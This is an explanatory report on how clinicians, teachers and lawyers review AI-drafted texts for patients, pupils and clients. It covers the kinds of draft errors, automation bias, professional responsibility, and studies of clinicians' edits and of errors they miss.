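# How professionals review AI drafts meant for patients, pupils and clients

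## What it means to review an AI draft

Doctors, teachers and lawyers now often start with AI-generated text when they write, for example, a reply to a patient, a worksheet for pupils or a letter to a client. This text is an AI draft until a professional approves, changes or discards it. The recipient is the patient, pupil or client whom the finished text is for or about. Review covers everything the professional does between receiving the draft and approving it.

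Suppose a mother writes to her daughter's doctor through a patient portal, the messaging part of an electronic health record. The girl is four and has had a fever since last night, and the mother wants to know whether to bring her in. Within seconds, an AI-drafted reply appears under the message. It says that fever is common at this age and that the girl's vaccinations are up to date. It also says that ibuprofen and plenty to drink should help, and that the mother should ring if the fever lasts more than three days. The wording is kind and nothing in it looks wrong. The doctor can send the draft, edit it, or discard it and write her own. Researchers have put doctors in much the same position in an experiment.

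*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, all from the United States. Seven took place in working clinics, and all seven used GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, inside Epic's medical record system. Clinicians using it chose between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply".

### Reading, editing, verification and approval

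"The doctor reviewed it" can mean any of four things, and a doctor can do any one of them without the others. She may have read the draft. She may have edited it, which means only that she changed its words. She may have verified it by comparing a claim in it with an independent source, for example by checking what it says about vaccinations against a child's immunisation record. Or she may have approved it by pressing send, and so taken responsibility for it.

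A clinician can read the draft, dislike it and start over. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians in the early pilots used, on average, no more than 20% of the drafts, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the unused drafts they had read.

She can also edit without verifying. She might add the girl's name and cut the line about fever being common, but never check the claim about vaccinations. Software logs capture editing far better than checking. In a 2024 pilot by Afshar and colleagues, which began with 27 physicians and used GPT-4, only 2.6% of the drafts went out with little or no editing. That figure does not show that the physicians checked the drafts carefully, because a doctor who rewrites every greeting and never opens a record would produce the same number.

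A reviewer can also check a draft and change nothing. A doctor who opens the immunisation record, finds that the claim is true and sends the draft unchanged has done what a patient would want. But the log of edits would look the same if she had sent the draft without reading it.

The clearest records of approval without verification come from law, because judges document it in writing. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, describes *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a mortgage dispute that reached a New York appeals court. The defendant's opening brief cited six cases that do not exist. His lawyer eventually conceded that AI had been used in preparing the papers and claimed that they had been checked. The court counted at least 23 invented cases across five filings, more than half of them submitted after the other side had raised the problem. Somebody may have read the briefs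 through, but reading alone would have revealed little, since an invented citation has the same form as a real one.

### Three kinds of fault

The draft to the mother could be wrong in three ways, and the doctor would need something different to find each of them.

The draft could contain a false statement. For example, the girl may have missed a measles vaccination, which would make the reassuring line about her vaccinations untrue. A worksheet that dates the Great Fire of London to 1665 instead of 1666 has the same kind of fault, as does a legal brief that cites an invented case. Rovini adds other legal examples, including made-up quotations, made-up rules and slanted readings of real judgments. Reviewers can catch a false statement by reading alone only if they already know the truth. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), a policy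 paper for England, makes this point about teachers, who can sense-check an AI system's output only if they have knowledge to compare it with. A history teacher will probably notice the wrong date for the fire. A doctor with several hundred children on her list won't remember all their vaccination dates, so she needs to check the record. A lawyer needs to read the judgment itself, because confirming that a case exists won't reveal whether the draft gives a slanted reading of it.

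An omission is something the recipient needed that the draft leaves out. The reply to the mother contains no question about whether the girl is drinking or has a rash. A school's instruction sheet for a chemistry practical might not mention goggles, and a law office's letter might explain a tenant's defence against eviction without giving the deadline for filing it.

Some evidence suggests that failing to ask questions is a particular weakness of AI drafts in medicine. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' replies to portal messages with drafts from three models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers (Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B). Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Without special adaptation, the models asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and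 about medication in 5%. These drafts offered a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians, and a treatment plan 82% of the time, compared with 19%.

The gap is probably somewhat smaller in everyday practice, because two of the three sets of clinician replies came from paid clinicians whom the researchers had given a list of themes that included asking questions. Adding those themes to the models' instructions raised the share of drafts with a symptom question to 26%, which suggests that a good part of the problem can be fixed. The figures exclude larger commercial models and patients under 18, so they don't apply directly to the feverish girl.

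Omissions are hard to find by reading a draft, because there is no sentence to question. The reviewer has to work out what a complete reply would contain, from experience or a checklist, and compare the draft with that. The missing information may not be in the record either. For example, when a mother writes to a doctor about her sick daughter, only the mother knows whether the girl is drinking fluids, so the doctor has to ask her.

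The last kind of fault is text that is accurate in general but wrong for the recipient. Ibuprofen is ordinary advice for a child with a fever, but if the child has chronic kidney disease, her doctors will usually want her to avoid it. A doctor reviewing the draft wouldn't catch the mistake by looking up ibuprofen in a reference book, because the general advice is sound. The doctor has to know about the kidney disease already or find it in the child's record.

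Sometimes the text is wrong for the person reading it. Gabriel Tse and colleagues at Stanford had GPT-4 answer 300 portal messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, most of them written by parents or other caregivers. Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024) reports that two of the replies gave caregivers confidential information about the patient that they had not asked for. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but Tse pointed out that a health system may handle thousands of messages a week.

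For a teacher, the equivalent is a correct explanation of subtraction that uses a method the class has never seen. The Department for Education raised a similar concern when it warned that a tool may not have been trained on the English curriculum. For a lawyer, it might be a sound letter in dense legal English to a client who reads English with difficulty. Whether reading the draft is enough to catch the problem depends on the reviewer. A teacher who has had the class since September will probably see it at once, but a substitute who met the class that morning probably won't.

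### What makes a recipient vulnerable

An error that gets past the reviewer may still do no harm if the recipient catches it. Recipients are vulnerable to the extent that they cannot notice an error, cannot question it or cannot undo its effects.

An eight-year-old has almost no chance of noticing that the date 1665 on a worksheet is wrong, because she is learning the date from that worksheet. She is also unlikely to contradict her teacher. But the teacher can correct the date next week, and little has been lost. An error is more serious in a text that feeds into a decision about a child's safety at home, because a wrong decision there may be impossible to reverse. GTC Scotland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance from the Scottish teaching regulator, rules out AI for decisions about welfare and safeguarding.

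The feverish four-year-old cannot read the reply, so she depends on her mother to notice any mistakes. Her mother may well spot the problem with the ibuprofen if a kidney specialist has warned her about it, but she is much less likely to realise that the doctor should have asked about a rash.

Adult patients vary a great deal in how readily they message their doctors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 American studies. People with limited English or low health literacy (the ability to find and understand health information) used the portals less, and some patients held back from writing for fear of overburdening their doctor. A patient who hesitates to send a first message seems unlikely to send a second one asking whether the answer was right. AI drafts may also be hard for some patients to read. In a 2024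 study from the review, the GPT-4 drafts that primary care physicians judged usable were longer and linguistically more complex than replies by health professionals.

A legal aid client, someone who cannot afford a lawyer and gets one free or at reduced cost, is weak on all three counts. This is an inference from the client's position, not a research finding, but it seems sound. The tenant whose letter lacks the filing date does not know there is one. She may not feel free to press a free lawyer, and she can't pay another for a second opinion. If she has already lost her home, correcting the letter will do little to help her.

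Even a patient who seems to be the opposite of all this can miss an omission in a draft. Suppose an engineer of 45, who is fluent, well informed and quick to complain, writes to her doctor about feeling tired, and the doctor approves a draft advising more sleep. If the draft had named a drug she doesn't take, she would have phoned within the hour. But if it should have asked whether she had been losing weight, she cannot notice that the question is missing. If the tiredness turns out to be an early sign of cancer, the delay cannot be undone. She also cannot rely on the style of the reply to alert her to a problem. In another 2024 study in the same review, also with GPT-4, patient advisers could not tell AI replies from human ones for 76% of messages.

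So vulnerability depends on the fault as well as on the person. This makes everybody vulnerable to some degree, but the word is still useful because the degree varies. The engineer has a decent chance of catching any false statement about her own life, while the four-year-old has no chance of catching one about his.

### Automation bias and the two error rates

The doctor may not open the immunisation record even if it is one click away. She may have no time, or she may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when there is evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The second form fits cases where the draft leaves something out, as when it contains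 no question about drinking and the doctor doesn't ask one either. According to the same article, various measures can reduce the bias, but none reliably removes it.

A mammogram experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 shows how strongly wrong suggestions can sway reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats it as the clearest estimate available of this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell less, from 82% to 46%.

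These numbers are for categories on scans rather than letters, so they should not be applied to AI drafts. The review raises the plausible concern that fluent, confident prose makes the bias worse, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Two measures describe how well a review works. The detection rate is the share of erroneous drafts that reviewers correct before approval. The remaining error rate is the share of approved texts that still contain an error, and it depends on how many drafts were wrong to begin with. If 10 drafts in 100 contain an error and reviewers correct six of them, the detection rate is 60% and the remaining error rate is 4%. Both are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody records the errors that everyone missed. Researchers therefore plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers find.

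### Who answers for the approved text

The formal rules are nearly the same in the three professions, and they hold whoever approves the text responsible for it. For American lawyers, the main statement is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. As Rovini summarises it, lawyers must understand what AI tools can and cannot do, and must independently verify the output before they rely on it in client work or in court. The association's opinions are advisory, but courts have binding rules. In New York, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its contentions are not frivolous. In *LeTennier*, the court fined the lawyer $5,000 over the invented cases and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. The client also had to pay $2,500.

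The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) explicitly covers tools that manage a doctor's inbox. It says doctors remain responsible for all their clinical decisions and should check that AI output is accurate and appropriate for the individual patient before they use it. England's government gives teachers much the same instruction in the Education Hub's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025), but the final responsibility rests with the school or college as well as the teacher.

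Accuracy and appropriateness correspond to two of the three kinds of fault, but neither passage mentions the third, omissions. Medical Protection (2026), an organisation that advises and defends doctors, says doctors are responsible for making sure that AI-written consultation notes leave out nothing potentially relevant. The New Zealand duty to check applies only "as far as is reasonably practicable", and the Council does not say how much checking that means for a doctor with many messages still to answer at the end of the day.

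## What clinicians change when they edit an AI draft

Comparing AI drafts with the versions doctors approved shows what doctors change during review. The most detailed comparison is of clinical notes (the written records of visits) rather than replies to patients.

### Notes drafted from recorded visits

Many clinics now use ambient AI, software that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the note from it. American patients can often read the finished note through their portal, and other clinicians rely on it later. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 such notes at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial tools between September 2024 and August 2025.

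The researchers first ran a program that compared each draft with its final version word by word and marked 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. Because a changed word often makes no sense without its sentence, they grouped these changes into 713 edits, each made up of the sentences that a change or a cluster of changes touched. Eight coders then labelled the edits by subject. One edit could get several labels, for instance if a clinician corrected a drug and a symptom in the same sentence, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

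Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnosis in 25.9%. Only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded, and 3.1% changed the tone, for example by adding that it was a pleasure to see the patient. In one medication edit, the clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Keppra is an epilepsy drug and BID means twice a day, so the draft had the drug and the timing but no usable dose.

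Clinicians at Irvine mostly edited the substance of their notes. The shares are approximate because the coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Guo and colleagues also had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the draft or the clinician was right. When a clinician changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, for example, the draft was probably wrong, but Guo and colleagues couldn't confirm it.

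That study also can't show how often clinicians edit, because the researchers picked only notes that contained edits. A pilot at another Californian university hospital, UC Davis, gives a rough answer. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 physicians who used an ambient tool there in July and August 2024 (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Of the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. In the median note they changed 9% of the words.

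Clinicians varied widely in how much they edited. One Davis physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a similar spread among 207 clinicians. Of these, 28 changed far more of the wording than most of their colleagues, probably because they restructured whole drafts.

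Only a small share of edits change how certain a note sounds, but they matter because a note that states a suspected disease as fact can mislead everyone who reads it later. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 62,811 note sections for hedging words such as "likely" and "may". In about 10% of the sections, clinicians had replaced text and, in doing so, added, removed or swapped such words. They made the wording less certain in 3,440 of these sections and more certain in 2,516, and the most common single swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

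The shift towards caution may be smaller than it looks. The clinicians' replacement text contained 49% more hedging words than the original, but it was also about 43% longer, so length alone could account for much of the increase.

Comparing a draft with the edited note doesn't show why the clinician changed it. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 Irvine clinicians who used Abridge, a commercial ambient tool, in early 2026. Seventeen of them talked about keeping the record accurate. One had seen a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. But 25 talked about billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence, and 26 wanted notes that looked more professional or were quicker to read. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not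 lupus", for legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently. That may well be good medicine too, but it doesn't mean the draft misreported the visit.

*Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates "global" edits to AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, which most clinicians would make if they had the same draft and patient record, from personal edits, which are less likely to be shared. Adding a specialist's consultation that the draft left out would presumably be global, and turning paragraphs into bullet points is more likely to be personal, but a count of edits includes both without distinguishing them.

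### Answers to cataract patients

A clinician editing a note can draw on her memory of the visit, but when she answers a patient's written question, she has only the question, her general knowledge and perhaps the record. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied such answers with nine eye surgeons at Sankara Eye Hospital in India in June and July 2025. The study collected answers from three different surgeons to each of 144 common questions about cataract surgery. One surgeon wrote an answer from scratch. Another received a draft from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and could edit it directly. The third received the same kind of draft but could change it only by typing instructions to the system, such as to remove a sentence.

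The surgeons edited 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%) directly and 51 (35.4%) through instructions, and approved the rest unchanged. One surgeon disliked direct editing because it meant finding a place for each new sentence and matching it to the draft's grammar, both of which the instruction system handled. This may partly explain why the surgeons used instructions more often. In five cases, however, the system did something other than what the surgeon had asked, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third.

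Across both ways of editing, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings. The surgeons found the drafts too long and too formal, and they almost always cut closing lines that told the patient to consult a doctor. Many of the other changes adapted the answers for Indian patients. Surgeons converted dollars to rupees, for example, and replaced the name of one surgical technique with the name of a more common local one. One added a warning to avoid sunlight and dusty places after the operation.

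Some corrections mattered a good deal. One question was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation, and the draft's answer was no. A surgeon who edited the text directly changed this to yes and explained that needles are a standard part of some steps. Another surgeon, who revised the draft by instructing the system, only had it remove the first sentence. This removed the false statement, but unless the rest of the answer dealt with needles, a patient would still not know whether they are used.

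Another draft told patients to eat nothing for six hours before surgery. One surgeon pointed out that cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic, which requires only two hours of fasting, and that they can have a light breakfast.

The surgeons could spot both errors without looking anything up, because each of them performed at least ten cataract operations a week. But they did not always fix the errors they caught. One surgeon, who advised patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left "1 week" in a draft because it was "not completely wrong". Others said they had also left small points uncorrected when an answer seemed good enough. Sharma and colleagues treat this as automation bias. It could also be ordinary tolerance of a colleague's different practice, though a surgeon who accepts enough of these small differences will end up giving the model's advice instead of their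 own.

Other surgeons in the study still rated the edited and approved answers higher than the unaided ones. Two of them scored each answer for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing how it had been produced. They rated 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 after direct editing and 5 after editing through instructions. The unaided answers averaged about 90 characters, against more than 330 for the others, so they had less room for warnings. When a patient asked about rest, one answer said only that bed rest was unnecessary and daily activities could resume, and raters marked it as inaccurate and harmful.

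The comparison has no fourth group of only unedited drafts. The surgeons left most answers in the two AI groups unedited, so the lower counts may be due more to GPT-4o than to the surgeons' editing.

Colleagues' ratings can also miss problems. A rater whose own rule is one week would see nothing wrong with the hair-washing answer, even though the surgeon who approved it would have said two weeks. The questions were general and came without patient records, so no rater could tell whether an answer suited a particular person. The raters judged likely harm, not actual outcomes, and the researchers did not ask patients what they thought of the answers. The counts were so small that a handful of different judgements would change the results. It seems fair to conclude that these surgeons produced safer answers with drafts than without them under the study's conditions, but not that their editing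 had made the drafts safe.

### What the drafts lack, and whether editing supplies it

The cataract surgeons cut more often than they added, which would be a problem where a draft's main fault is an omission. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from Ohio State University, gives some idea of how often this happens in replies to patients. Two primary care physicians judged 201 draft replies to real messages against a standard framework for good medical communication. The drafts came from the university's pilot of Epic's tool between September 2023 and April 2024, when the tool ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model.

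The drafts were fairly good at courtesy and at setting out next steps, but worse at gathering information. The reviewers credited 43 drafts with useful questions but marked 60 down for problems such as asking a redundant question or concentrating on a side issue. One draft agreed to a blood test that a patient had requested, when the doctor needed to hear more of the patient's history first. Drafts acknowledged a patient's emotion well in 9 cases and poorly or not at all in 17. In 89 cases the information provided was unsuitable. For instance, a patient who asked about donating a kidney got an answer about donating blood.

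Part of the trouble was that, for most messages, the software could see the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but not the clinic notes. Newer models with access to fuller records should supply information better, but their follow-up questions may take longer to improve. Seegmiller and colleagues, whose tests included the 2025 models Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still identify asking patients for more information as a particular weakness.

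These gaps matter little if the clinician fills them before sending. Lee and colleagues asked the two physicians whether they would use each draft, but did not study edited replies. About 74% of the drafts had at least one shortcoming. Even so, the physicians would on average have used at least part of 57% of the replies to general messages and 45% of the replies to clerical ones. Of the general drafts that each would have used, one physician thought 26% needed major edits and the other thought 65% did.

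In other studies, clinicians sometimes added what the drafts lacked. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch hospital study published in 2025, shows one draft beside the reply the clinician sent. The patient had had norovirus, a stomach bug, and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for three weeks and suggested waiting until then. The clinician kept hardly any of the draft. The reply they sent opened with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high and invited further questions.

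Discarding most of an AI draft after starting from it may be fairly common. The 100 clinicians in the Dutch study started from the draft for 529 of their 919 replies, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 of those.

In a 2024 study of GPT-4 drafts that Hu and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, examples showed physicians keeping the pleasantries and rewriting the substance. Both patterns are plausible, since a busy doctor may be happy to keep a draft's kind words but can do so only if the draft contains some.

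Clinicians' additions are most visible in notes. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, published in 2026, covers 248 notes by 20 doctors. In the median note, the doctors added 50 words and deleted none. Several clinicians in the Irvine interviews also said they noted that the patient had denied certain symptoms when the draft left this out. These clinicians had been in the room, so they could compare the draft with what they remembered, and a missing finding would stand out. A doctor reading a draft reply has no such memory to help her notice which question the draft should have asked.

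A Stanford study hints that omissions get past clinicians more easily than other faults. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to look for errors in 1,570 draft replies from late 2024 and early 2025. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts and discarded the other 1,438. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the discarded ones. Obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or data, were rarer in the used drafts. But a few kinds of omission were slightly more common in them, including not directing the patient to more urgent care and not saying which symptoms to watch for.

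This fits the idea that clinicians screen out what looks wrong but overlook what is missing. But the evidence is thin. The increases were about one percentage point or less, and the drafts clinicians used contained only 36 errors in total, so one or two drafts could account for the pattern. The AI system's error detection was also imperfect. In a sample of 100 drafts, it found errors in 36, while a physician found errors in 57. The researchers also assessed the drafts rather than the final replies, so the clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending them.

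Clinicians do fill gaps in AI drafts, but none of these studies counts how often they add a question the draft should have asked.

### Why edit rates cannot measure verification

The scoping review of portal messaging by Guo and colleagues lists edit distance among the common measures in studies of AI-drafted replies. Edit distance is roughly the number of changes needed to turn a draft into the final text. It is a reasonable measure of how much work clinicians put into editing, but it does not measure how carefully they check the draft, and better software for counting edits would not change that.

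An edit shows that the clinician noticed something and acted on it, but not how she noticed it or whether she looked at anything else. The surgeon who corrected the answer about needles knew the truth from the operating theatre and didn't need a source. A doctor who corrects a dose may have opened the medication list, or she may remember what she prescribed. Even a correct and important edit is therefore weak evidence that the clinician verified the claim, and no evidence that she checked the next sentence.

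A heavily edited draft was not necessarily faulty. In the Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as family doctors. Yet when the physicians assessed a sample of drafts for errors, the ear, nose and throat doctors gave all 26 of theirs a perfect score, while some of the family doctors' drafts scored less than half marks. The ear, nose and throat doctors were presumably rewriting for reasons other than accuracy, but only three took part and the two sets of data do not cover the same notes, so this is only an illustration.

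An unedited draft is even harder to interpret. As with the immunisation record, the log looks the same whether the clinician checked the draft or never read it, and an unread draft may still be correct. The clinician may also have read the draft and disagreed with it but left it unchanged, as the surgeon in the cataract study did with the hair-washing advice.

Comparing edit rates between settings can mislead because the drafts differ. The cataract surgeons left 76% of drafts untouched when they could edit directly, while the Davis physicians left 15% of their notes untouched. The surgeons' drafts answered general questions in a few sentences, whereas a visit note contains many details about one person, any of which might need changing. The gap therefore doesn't show that the surgeons were less careful.

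Counts of edits to used drafts also leave out the errors that clinicians catch in drafts they discard. A doctor who spots a dangerous error in a draft reply may well write her own from scratch instead of repairing it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, an analysis of software logs from 75 health professionals in New York in 2023 and 2024, put draft use at 19.4%. But the software wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages received no reply at all, so low use doesn't show that the professionals were rejecting bad drafts.

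Taylor and colleagues suggest a more modest use for edit rates, in which hospitals track the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all as an early sign that vigilance is changing. A sudden jump in untouched notes would be worth investigating, but a fall in edits doesn't by itself show that clinicians are checking less carefully. Suppose they edit 40% of drafts in January and 20% in June. They may be checking as well as ever if the software now makes half as many mistakes, but they are probably letting more through if it makes just as many. The hospital needs an independent count of the errors in the drafts to tell which, and experiments with planted errors provide one.

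## Which errors clinicians miss, and why

Nobody can work out what share of faulty AI drafts doctors miss without knowing how many drafts were faulty before the review. Suppose a clinic's doctors corrected 60 faulty drafts last month. They missed about 14% if 70 drafts were faulty, but 70% if 200 were.

The errors clinicians miss are hard to identify afterwards. Someone has to check the drafts again, and that second check will also miss some, as the AI check by Chen and colleagues did.

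Clinicians' own notes can also be an unreliable standard for judging AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. The notes came from two public collections that researchers use as answer keys to score AI-drafted notes. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Clinicians did not confirm most of these findings, so the true numbers may be lower. Even so, a researcher who trusted such notes would probably mark some correct AI statements as errors and miss some real errors.

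Planting errors avoids the problem, because the researchers know what is wrong with each draft and where. But they also choose which kinds of errors reviewers see and how many of each, and the miss rate for misspelled drug names may not predict the miss rate for overlooked emergencies.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In April 2025, Biro and colleagues published the main experiment of this kind on replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, editing each draft if they wished before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four of the drafts contained an error, and the researchers checked whether it remained in the version the doctor sent.

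Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, which can kill if it reaches the lungs. The fourth treated a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis is an emergency in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, and it can also cause vomiting and stomach pain.

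At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. The average doctor missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, and 15 missed the diabetic emergency, which implies that about 13 missed each of the others. One doctor corrected all four drafts, while the other 19 each sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text and left the error in. A hospital's software would log those replies as edited.

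In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 80% said they reduced mental workload. Fewer thought they were accurate (70%) or safe to use (75%). At least 14 of the 15 doctors who considered the drafts safe had just sent one with an error in it. They could still rate the drafts well because 14 of the 18 had nothing seriously wrong with them, and a doctor who doesn't notice an error has no reason to mark the tool down for it. A hospital therefore can't tell from a satisfaction survey whether its doctors are catching mistakes.

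With only 20 doctors, the detection rates are imprecise. If five of 20 catch an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. There was also only one error of each type, so the results can't show whether doctors generally miss emergencies more often than spelling mistakes.

The setting was artificial too. A doctor in her own clinic might know the child, ring the mother or ask a nurse to do so, but she can't do any of that with an invented patient. She also has less reason to be careful when nobody will come to harm. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this objection some support. Nine of the 13 studies it collected on automation bias found the bias, but many of those nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those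 in their own work. But Biro's participants were experts doing a familiar kind of task, so the objection only partly applies.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without AI drafts, so nobody can say how many of the misses the drafts caused. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug anyway. Writing from scratch is not necessarily safer, since the cataract surgeons who wrote unaided gave more answers that their colleagues considered harmful than those who started from drafts. Biro and colleagues found that doctors reviewed faulty drafts poorly, but did not measure whether patients would be better off without the drafts.

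A larger repeat of the experiment would help, but there seems to be no newer one with errors planted in patient messages, clinical notes or discharge summaries. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues still used the 20 doctors in Biro's study as the human comparison for their own results.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan, led from Lahore, that compared two groups of doctors. The trial tested diagnostic advice to doctors rather than drafts addressed to patients, but the advice came from a language model and the researchers planted errors in it. The 44 doctors took part between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

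In *Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors had to name up to three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

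Doctors who received the unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

The harm from a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages, because they appear to include the half of the flawed group's cases that came with unaltered advice. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

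Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice and doesn't show how the doctors would have done with none. It does show that these doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of instruction. The trial had no untrained group, so, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, it doesn't show that the training was useless. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, enrolled 72 doctors to test a nudge against automation bias, but it again used diagnostic cases.

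Wrong AI drafts to patients could well be harder for doctors to resist than wrong advice, though neither experiment tested this. A doctor in the Lahore trial had to decide to consult the advice and then write her own answer. An AI draft is already written, and the doctor has to act to stop it from going out.

Both experiments also contained many errors, with faults in more than a fifth of Biro's drafts and half of the advice given to the flawed-advice group in Lahore. Harm can be rare when the AI is mostly right. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists used a model that made its own mistakes rather than planted ones. Their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's answer in 0.6% of all AI-assisted observations, and 0.2% met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.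 These percentages include the many observations in which the AI was right. A pathologist who accepted every wrong answer could produce the same small percentage if the model was seldom wrong. The figures therefore suggest that harm was rare with that model, but they don't measure how often pathologists missed its errors.

### Four possible explanations

The remedy depends on why a doctor missed the error. A reference source can help a doctor who doesn't know the current vaccine advice, but not one who knows it and has stopped reading drafts closely.

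The simplest explanation is that clinicians don't know enough to spot the errors they miss. A review cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* found that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. If gaps in knowledge explain the misses, doctors should make the same mistakes when they work without AI, and more expert doctors should catch more errors.

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues supports the prediction about expertise. When the suggested category was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists rated 25% of the mammograms correctly, barely more than inexperienced ones, and only the very experienced did much better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Knowledge evidently gives some protection, but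 even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

Biro's four errors fit this explanation less well. Vaccination advice changes often, and a busy doctor may well have lost track of it. She is much more likely to know that a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis needs urgent care. If ignorance were the main cause, the doctors should have missed the vaccine error far more often than the other three, but they didn't. This is only weak evidence, because there was just one error of each type.

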